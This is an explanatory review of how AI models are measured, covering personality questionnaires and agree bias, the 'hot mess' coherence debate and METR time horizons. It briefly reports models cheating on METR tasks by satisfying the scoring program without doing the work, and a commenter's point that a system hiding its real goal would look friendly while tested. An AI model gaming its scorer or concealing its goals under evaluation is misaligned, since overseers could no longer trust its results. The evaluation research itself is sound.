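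Dorner and colleagues didn't formally test whether the intercepts were the same for people and models either, but answers to a different questionnaire strongly suggest that they differ. It has 50 items, and about a million people had answered it online. All three models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. This agree bias is the gap between the answer to one statement and the reversed answer to its opposite. For example, a model that gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" has a bias of 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. People average close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models 1.5. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not conclusive.

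The two answers in this example average 3, an ordinary score for extraversion. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on the BFI-2 also lie near the middle of the scale, so a model whose answers don't depend on the content of the questions can appear to have a typical human personality.

### Fifty-six newer models

The models that Dorner and colleagues tested are now very old, and there were only three of them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They treated each model as one respondent, with no invented characters, and compared the models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, their model of the answers is

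average on ordinary items = trait + bias

average on reversed items = 6 − trait + bias

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on ordinary items have low averages on reversed ones, so the two averages correlate negatively. If respondents differ mainly in bias, the averages correlate positively. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, where r is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

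Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale rather than towards agreement. More capable models had less bias. On the questionnaires and tasks that included both kinds of item, the average bias was 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for people. The ten proprietary models are too few to analyse separately, so the 84% may not describe them well.

Meyer and colleagues also explain how bias can produce a high alpha. For a scale of k items with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly

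kr / (1 + (k−1)r)

On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average correlation between items of 0.61. Ten such items would give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. If bias caused all of that correlation and five of the ten items were reversed, the average correlation would drop to about −0.07, because items worded in opposite directions would correlate at −0.61. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' average correlation, compared with −0.41 in people.

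These results concern differences between models. If developers train all their models to have much the same personality, the models' traits will differ little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. So Meyer and colleagues are right not to conclude that models lack stable dispositions.

Some earlier results were more favourable. Serapio-García and colleagues found that a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that the study created its sample by putting character descriptions in the prompts. Playing a described character consistently is a real ability, but it doesn't show what the model is like without the description.

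### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires might fail because they ask about the wrong things. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a language model. In their 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, Ye and colleagues argued that researchers had so far carried human constructs over to models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour that does differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times.

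Contreras found five factors and kept 100 items that measured them well. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same factors appeared when he analysed each half of the runs separately. But the overall structure fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.65 at best, so even this questionnaire would not have met the standard Dorner and colleagues applied. Contreras relies on the factors' replication instead.

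He then compared the answers with behaviour. The models responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 responses. Three language models also rated the responses, but none rated those from its own developer's models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
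| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were noisy, but they agreed well enough with the model ratings to show that the models behave differently from one another. The models' self-reports were almost unrelated to those differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below average for guardedness, but people rated its responses slightly above average. Self-report also did not predict boldness or deference, the factors closest to agency in the personality sense.

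Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and ratings. That is fairly close to the maximum Contreras could expect, since noise in the ratings limited it to about 0.56. But with 25 models, the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

Twenty-five models are too few to settle the result for any single factor, but the average is more precise, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.18. Better wording for machines therefore didn't fix self-report. Some of the gap may come from the format, since the questionnaire also included questions about what the model would do in a described situation, and these ranked the models in an order unrelated to that from the agree-or-disagree items on the same behaviour.

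Contreras also warns researchers who use language models to validate such questionnaires. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, but a researcher who used only the models' ratings would have concluded that the scale was valid.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues gave three established human questionnaires to 17 models and found a similar gap. Rewording the questions changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

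Jung and colleagues found that language models' test scores did not predict their behaviour well, even though the scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism, for example, tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. The researchers also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Test scores had at best a weak positive correlation with the matching behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores for prejudice tended to show more of it in their letters and recommendations.

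One possible explanation is that developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements. This would lower scores on several questionnaires together, making the scores correlate, without having the same effect on the reference letters that models write. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but described female candidates with many words like "warm" and "generous", a pattern that can hurt women applying for jobs.

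Each construct had only one task, and counting stereotyped words is a rough proxy for sexism. With so few models, a correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.5 in either direction. It is therefore safer to conclude that the questionnaires failed to predict behaviour than that they predict the opposite behaviour.

### New tests or adapted ones

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests for it. They compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot was dead. In their view, a human test can fail in two ways. Models may have the trait that the test is meant to measure, but the test items may relate to it differently than they do in people. Or the trait may not apply to models, as may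 be true of anxiety.

They also want tests that a false theory would probably fail. Finding that a model's average personality scores resemble people's is weak evidence, because a model that gives the same answer to every question can produce that result. A more demanding test would change a model's training, instructions or answer options and check whether the score changes as the theory predicts.

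The best reply to doubts about these questionnaires is that psychologists already know how to adapt a test for a new population. When they translate a questionnaire into another language, they rewrite items that don't work, collect new data and check the factors, loadings and intercepts again. For models, Jung and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the psychological theory but replacing abstract statements with tasks close to real use. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which might separate bias from trait without rewriting any items, though nobody has tested this.

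Adapted tests could also allow comparison with human scores. Psychologists can compare two groups if enough items work the same way in both, even if they have to replace the rest. A test written entirely for machines doesn't allow that comparison, which matters to someone asking whether a model has as much agency as a person, though it may not matter to someone choosing between two models.

Sühr and colleagues would accept a human construct if there were substantial evidence that it applied to models, so the two sides are closer than the position paper's title suggests. Contreras's results count against assuming that a new test will be better because it was written for machines. His questionnaire had more suitable questions than the BFI-2 but still revealed little about models' behaviour. The evidence so far favours checking any test, new or adapted, against what models do.

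### Tests with right answers

The failure of self-report questionnaires is weaker evidence against performance tests, such as reasoning puzzles. A model has to do some reasoning to solve a new puzzle, but it can agree with "I finish what I start" without being persistent. Response bias also affects performance tests less. A model that always agrees gets the highest possible score on a questionnaire with no reversed items, but one that always picks option B on a four-option exam gets about 25%.

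Meyer and colleagues found that "behavioural" tasks were no better than questionnaires, but their example, choosing between two lotteries, has no correct answer, like a questionnaire item. A model can prefer whichever lottery is labelled B, and a researcher who always labels the riskier lottery B will mistake this habit for a preference for risk.

Performance tests have also predicted other results better than questionnaires have. The plain average in Zhu's study explained 77% of the variance in hidden economic benchmarks, partly because newer models are better at everything. Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 corresponds to less than 1% of the variance.

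Tests with right answers can still fail when given to machines, as digit span does when a model simply copies the digits. Sühr and colleagues give another example from the exam benchmark MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If the total score is an average over all questions, training a model on law can raise it much more than training it equally well on chemistry, even if neither makes the model more intelligent in general.

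Researchers could measure a model's agency by giving it work to do instead of asking it to describe itself. They could give agents a long task, make some of their early attempts fail, and record how often they find another way to continue. They would then need to check that the results predicted persistence on different tasks and didn't just reflect reasoning ability.

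## Coherence as a measure of agency in people, animals and AI

Researchers could also use long tasks to score an agent's coherence, meaning how well its actions fit a consistent set of goals. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rest on the assumption that more intelligent systems will be more coherent. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in what he called the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If he is right, a sea anemone might score higher than a crow, and a crow higher than a person, which would make coherence an odd measure of agency.

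### Eleven people rank sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory against the opinions of 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, for a total of 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of the participants his hypothesis.

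The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

In a survey that Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot, entities with higher average ranks for intelligence tended to have lower average ranks for coherence. This was true among living creatures (including people), among organisations and among AI models. He plotted these trends but gave no correlation coefficients. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which made him suspect that they had understood the question differently.

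### Opinions about behaviour

The rankings are based on people's opinions of crows and companies, not on observations of their behavior. Raters may also have confused coherence with being easy to describe. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" explains nearly everything a thermostat does, while no single sentence does the same for a person with a job, two children and a choir. The thermostat looks coherent only in its usual surroundings. If someone holds a match under it in a freezing room, it will turn the heating off. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

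The three descriptions of coherence also refer to different qualities. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM about a later study, gives the example of someone who keeps making a commitment and abandoning it. No simple utility function explains the behaviour of that person or of someone with five unrelated hobbies, but only the first undermines their own goals and seems to lack agency.

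The wording of the intelligence question may have strengthened the trend. Sohl-Dickstein asked raters to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Raters who followed this instruction would not score an entity higher for achieving a lot by staying focused, or lower for being disorganised.

Even if the trend is real, less coherent agents can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that, roughly,

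effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

An animal with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. A person with a capability of 100 who applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, so the person can achieve more despite being less coherent. Estimating how much an agent can achieve therefore requires measuring both capability and coherence. The survey can't provide either measurement because ranks show the order of agents but not how far apart they are.

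### How fame can create a trade-off

Critics of the survey also object that the organisations on the list were probably famous ones, which can make two unrelated qualities look opposed. Imagine 400 organisations, with intelligence and coherence unrelated:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 100 | 100 |
| Unintelligent | 100 | 100 |

Half of the intelligent organisations are coherent, and so are half of the unintelligent ones, so the correlation between intelligence and coherence is zero. If an organisation becomes well known only when it is intelligent, coherent or both, the 100 that are neither remain obscure. Among the 300 well-known organisations, all of the unintelligent ones are coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. The correlation in this group is −0.5, even though intelligence doesn't make any organisation less coherent.

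Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known people and models. He asked only for "diverse" institutions, but someone who lists institutions from memory will mostly think of famous ones. Researchers could avoid this by drawing companies at random from a business register, though raters would then need to learn about each company before ranking it. Fame is a less convincing explanation for the animals, since people know of slugs for reasons other than their intelligence or coherence.

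### Measuring the scatter in errors

In a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The measure of incoherence, added up over all tasks, is

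error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and two automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 on both tests.

| | Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Test B | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

On test A, for example, the average result is 0.9, so the bias is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The model's error-incoherence is 0.25/0.90, or 28%. Most of its error is systematic, because it nearly always fails test B.

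Hägele and colleagues used this version for SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities. Those questions came from MMLU, GPQA and a set about AI safety, which includes questions about how the model feels about being switched off. The main models, all from 2025 and now old, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, most with at least 30 attempts per question.

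### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

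The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that errors vary more in longer attempts because of the questions, not the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them, so longer attempts would vary more whoever was answering. If people's errors on the same questions also varied more when they reasoned for longer, the questions would be a likely cause.

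The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models were more coherent. On the hardest group, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise even on the hardest questions. RobertM points out that Gemma 3 became more coherent with size in four of the five groups, and he thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which is a fair description. The results don't support a general rule that smarter systems are less coherent.

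A clearer rise appeared in an artificial task. The researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from being unable to follow the route to the lowest point, not from having a different goal.

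The score also depends on how people use a model. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A model that is quite incoherent when it answers once can therefore be much less so when a developer combines ten answers.

### The rock and the nearly perfect model

RobertM mainly criticizes the definition. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever errs, but variance makes up more than 99.99% of its error, so it counts as almost completely incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance and counts as perfectly coherent, as would a rock.

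The invented programming model shows that this affects ordinary models too. For a single test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Suppose that the model improves on test B until it passes 90% of the time, as it does on test A. Its total variance falls from 0.25 to 0.18, so its attempts agree with one another more than before. But its total error falls faster, from 0.90 to 0.20, so its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, rises from 28% to 90%.

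Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found the same problem in the multiple-choice version. They ran invented answers through the published code. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. For a whole set of questions, the measure is roughly

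answers that differ from the model's most common answer / answers that are wrong

When a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the error increases the denominator of this fraction but not the numerator. As larger models make fewer of these errors, the fraction can rise even if their answers vary less.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The results on GPQA were the same.

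The two sets of results are compatible. Hägele and colleagues asked what kind of errors remain, however many there are, and a rising score means that a larger share of them is scattered. But in everyday language, an agent that contradicts itself less often is more coherent, and the larger models improved by that standard.

A commenter replying to RobertM on behalf of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The commenter also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, and promised revisions. The revised paper uses the name "error-incoherence", but the formula still gives a nearly perfect model a high score.

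Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that a rock's score doesn't matter much because the researchers want to know how very capable systems will fail. A system that is very good at reaching goals but has the wrong one should fail the same way every time, so scattered errors are some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. This is reasonable, but a multiple-choice science question gives a system with a bad goal no reason to answer wrongly. RobertM adds that a system hiding its real goal would look friendly and incoherent while people were testing it.

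The safety questions are more relevant. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on nearly every attempt at one question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose that example because the answers varied so much. The question also relies on self-report, so it has the same weakness as the personality questionnaires.

### When variation isn't incoherence

Some variation in behaviour is deliberate. A good penalty taker in football shoots left on some days and right on others, because a goalkeeper could easily stop a predictable shot. A measure of coherence that treats all variation as noise would mistake this skill for incoherence.

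Inconsistent answers can also have innocent causes, and Graham and colleagues describe two. An agent may read an ambiguous question differently at different times, or it may not care about the answer, like someone who picks a different tea each morning. They therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups at the same time.

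Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

That version also got worse at school mathematics, so its contradictions might come from a general loss of ability. But several other retrained versions of GPT-4.1 kept their mathematics scores and still contradicted themselves more than the original. This is good evidence that coherence can vary separately from at least one kind of ability in language models. It doesn't show that the 16 ordinary models are coherent in general, because developers train models to answer many of these questions in a particular way. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the 16, although a second judge gave similar results.

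### Comparing people with people

The survey is weak evidence about whether smarter people are less coherent. The person who listed well-known people felt uncomfortable naming anyone with a reputation for being stupid, so the list included only people of average to high intelligence. The raters also knew these people mostly from the news, so they were judging reputations.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a better study would measure people's intelligence by IQ. To measure coherence, he would estimate how much of a limited resource, such as time or food, a living thing spends on activities that don't serve its survival or reproduction. That seems the wrong standard for people, since a childless astronomer who spends thirty years mapping one galaxy is behaving coherently. Researchers could instead ask several hundred adults to name their main goals for the year, then track how much of their free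 time they spend on them. The hot mess theory predicts that people with higher IQs would spend a smaller share of their free time on their goals. In the Dutch study by Choi and colleagues, people with more education made slightly more consistent choices, which suggests the opposite, though only for small decisions about money.

Researchers could also try measuring error-incoherence in people. A model can answer the same question 30 times with no memory of its earlier answers, but a person would remember, so people would need 30 similar questions. For example, one pupil might understand subtraction but slip once in twenty problems, while another always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and so gets 25 for 52 − 37. If every problem requires borrowing, the first pupil has a pass rate of 0.95 and an error-incoherence of 95%, while the second makes the same kind of mistake every time and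 has an error-incoherence of 0%.

Error-incoherence would fail the human-variation check as a measure of agency. If a low score meant more agency, the second pupil would have more agency than the first, which is absurd. Hägele and colleagues never proposed using it this way, but readers can easily take "incoherent" to mean "not pursuing a goal".

### From animals and organisations to models

A trend among people or among animals doesn't establish the same trend in another group, such as AI models. The survey allows a small test of whether rankings of living creatures predict those of AI models. Someone using only the former would have correctly predicted that smarter models would be ranked as less coherent, but would have greatly overestimated every model's coherence, because raters considered models far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. In terms of measurement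 invariance, the slopes had the same sign but the intercepts differed.

Sohl-Dickstein tentatively suggests that the gap exists because evolution preserves extra intelligence only if an animal uses it to survive and reproduce. But several commenters on RobertM's post note that AI companies directly train models to pursue long tasks without losing track of them. Larger and newer models could therefore become more coherent at such tasks even if more intelligent animals tend to be less coherent.

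Whether the trend carries over to AI depends on what causes it. If raters find complicated behaviour hard to describe, the trend will appear in ratings of any kind of entity and will not predict how that entity behaves. If clever animals seem incoherent because they do more kinds of things, a model that people use for tasks ranging from poetry to accounting may seem incoherent too, but a larger model need not seem less coherent than a smaller one that does the same single job.

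Organisations may lose coherence for yet another reason as they grow. One commenter thinks Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent. A large company has departments that compete for money and don't know what the others are doing. A single model has no departments, so the trend among organisations is a poor guide to what happens when developers make a model larger. It may be a better guide to what happens when hundreds of AI agents work on one project, since those agents also have to share information and may pursue conflicting sub-goals.

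## Human difficulty and working time as yardsticks for AI

The measures described so far score a person or a model without establishing what the score reflects. Some researchers instead use people to measure the tasks. If a programmer needs an hour to fix a bug, that hour is a rough measure of the size of the job, and researchers can give a model the same job without assuming that it thinks like a programmer. The argument from constraints still applies, but now to the time scale, which is useful for machines only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines.

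### From timed people to a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which Epoch AI compared with its capabilities index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR calculates it:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ranged from picking out a shell script among four files, which takes about 3 seconds, to software and machine-learning jobs that take many hours.
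2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that 30 and 120 minutes give 60.
3. Run a model on every task several times, and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

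chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 1/2. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^β has to be 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. If it is five times as long, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

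*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering projects, and 66 actions that take less than a minute. METR (2026) reported that horizons since 2019 had doubled every 196 days on both the old and new sets. The two results agree partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both calculations.

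### How well human time predicts success

In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variance in tasks' average success rates across models. Models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. So tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for different models, and human time follows that order quite well.

However, the tasks ranged from seconds to many hours, and a wide range strengthens almost any correlation. Among tasks of similar length, human time predicts success much less well. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome was therefore quite predictable for most of these tasks, but not from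 the time they take people.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They used the models' successes and failures to estimate how difficult each task was for models, then compared this difficulty with human time. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Allowing for this flat stretch made predictions on tasks left out of the fitting more accurate on average, by all 12 of their measures.

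Kwa and colleagues don't explain the flat stretch, but their review of 50 recorded human attempts offers a possible clue. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 12-minute task may take twice as long as a 6-minute one mainly because its instructions are longer, and longer instructions would make little difference to a model.

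Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the horizons from METR's approach almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the striking clarity of METR's trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real, which is probably right. But the trend looks much the same for unconverted ability scores, so it is good evidence that models are getting better at software tasks and weak evidence that human hours are the right unit.

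Time horizons also mix intelligence with agency. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. A model can therefore gain a longer horizon by reasoning better or by recovering from mistakes and not giving up, and the horizon alone doesn't distinguish these.

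### Whose hour?

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project, which makes a large difference to their times. Kwa and colleagues timed both contractors and the code's maintainers on several jobs from METR's own code. On the four jobs with both times, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113 minutes. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower, and one of their solutions still needed changes before METR could use it.

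The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the ratios between the two groups' times held generally, a task at the limit of a two-hour horizon would take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. Four jobs are too few to establish the ratio, but METR itself advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

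On the same jobs, contractors and models seem to have been slow for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of a real code base. The simplest job for the maintainers, writing comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. These models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) are now old, and newer ones may well manage it.

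Estimated times can be less accurate than measured ones. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified includes people's estimates of how long each fix should take. Kwa and colleagues converted the estimate "less than 15 minutes" into 3.9 minutes, then had contractors do four of these fixes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates were about right for two other fixes, which had been put at one to four hours.

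An error in human times that affects all tasks equally has little effect on the trend. If every time were twice its true value, all horizons would double, but their doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for easy tasks are too short, however, weak models get shorter horizons and progress looks faster. Horizons based on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that guessed human times explain part of the gap. In METR's current set, 29% of the tasks have a time set by an expert instead of a usable average of timed attempts.

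METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, but their own time horizon, measured by the method used for models, was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks they were more likely to finish. But a task's length is based only on the times of people who completed it, so if one contractor finishes in two hours and two others give up after five, it counts as a two-hour task. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, so a model that completes half of the eight-hour tasks may be doing better than the group of people used to set the scale.

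### Long tasks, cheating and other kinds of work

METR is running out of long tasks. The longest in its set take people about 30 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* says that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update logged in METR's data as of 6 October 2026. Margins of error are wide even well below 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

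The curve explains why the estimates become unstable. Take β as 0.86 again, and suppose that a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks determines its horizon:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% | 13 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours |
| 80% | 80 hours |
| 90% | 205 hours |

The last two horizons are far longer than any task in the set, so they depend entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the longest task. The results of a few attempts can move a model from one row to the next.

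Cheating has this effect too. METR scores its tasks with a computer program, and a model can sometimes satisfy the program without doing the work. METR's reviewers look for such attempts and decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. It did not consider these figures robust.

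No way of scoring a model's cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody has tested. METR dropped human attempts that broke the rules, for instance by using banned AI tools, so dropping the model's cheating attempts would treat humans and models alike. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, the remaining attempts will overstate its ability.

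The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's researchers found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how well AI does on them, and that Mertens and colleagues later found the same for a broad range of economic tasks. Where that link is weak, a model with a longer horizon isn't necessarily much more capable.

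Real jobs are also often messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. METR's longer tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features and at most 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may be exaggerated. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which suggests that messiness lowers success rates more than it slows their improvement.

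### Capability and generality without a population

A time horizon describes where a model's success falls to 50%. It doesn't describe how the model's successes are distributed around that point, which is what the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues captures. In that measure, capability is the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh. The exact formula for generality also needs a second integral, which gives more weight to success on difficult tasks:

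M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh

From these come the spread, S, and generality, Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

This works because a system that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it has an M of Ψ²/2. That makes 2M − Ψ² zero, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If any of its successes move to harder tasks while its capability stays the same, M increases, and so does the spread.

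Now suppose that difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10, and that systems A, B and C each solve half of the tasks:

| System | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | A random half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | Everything above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

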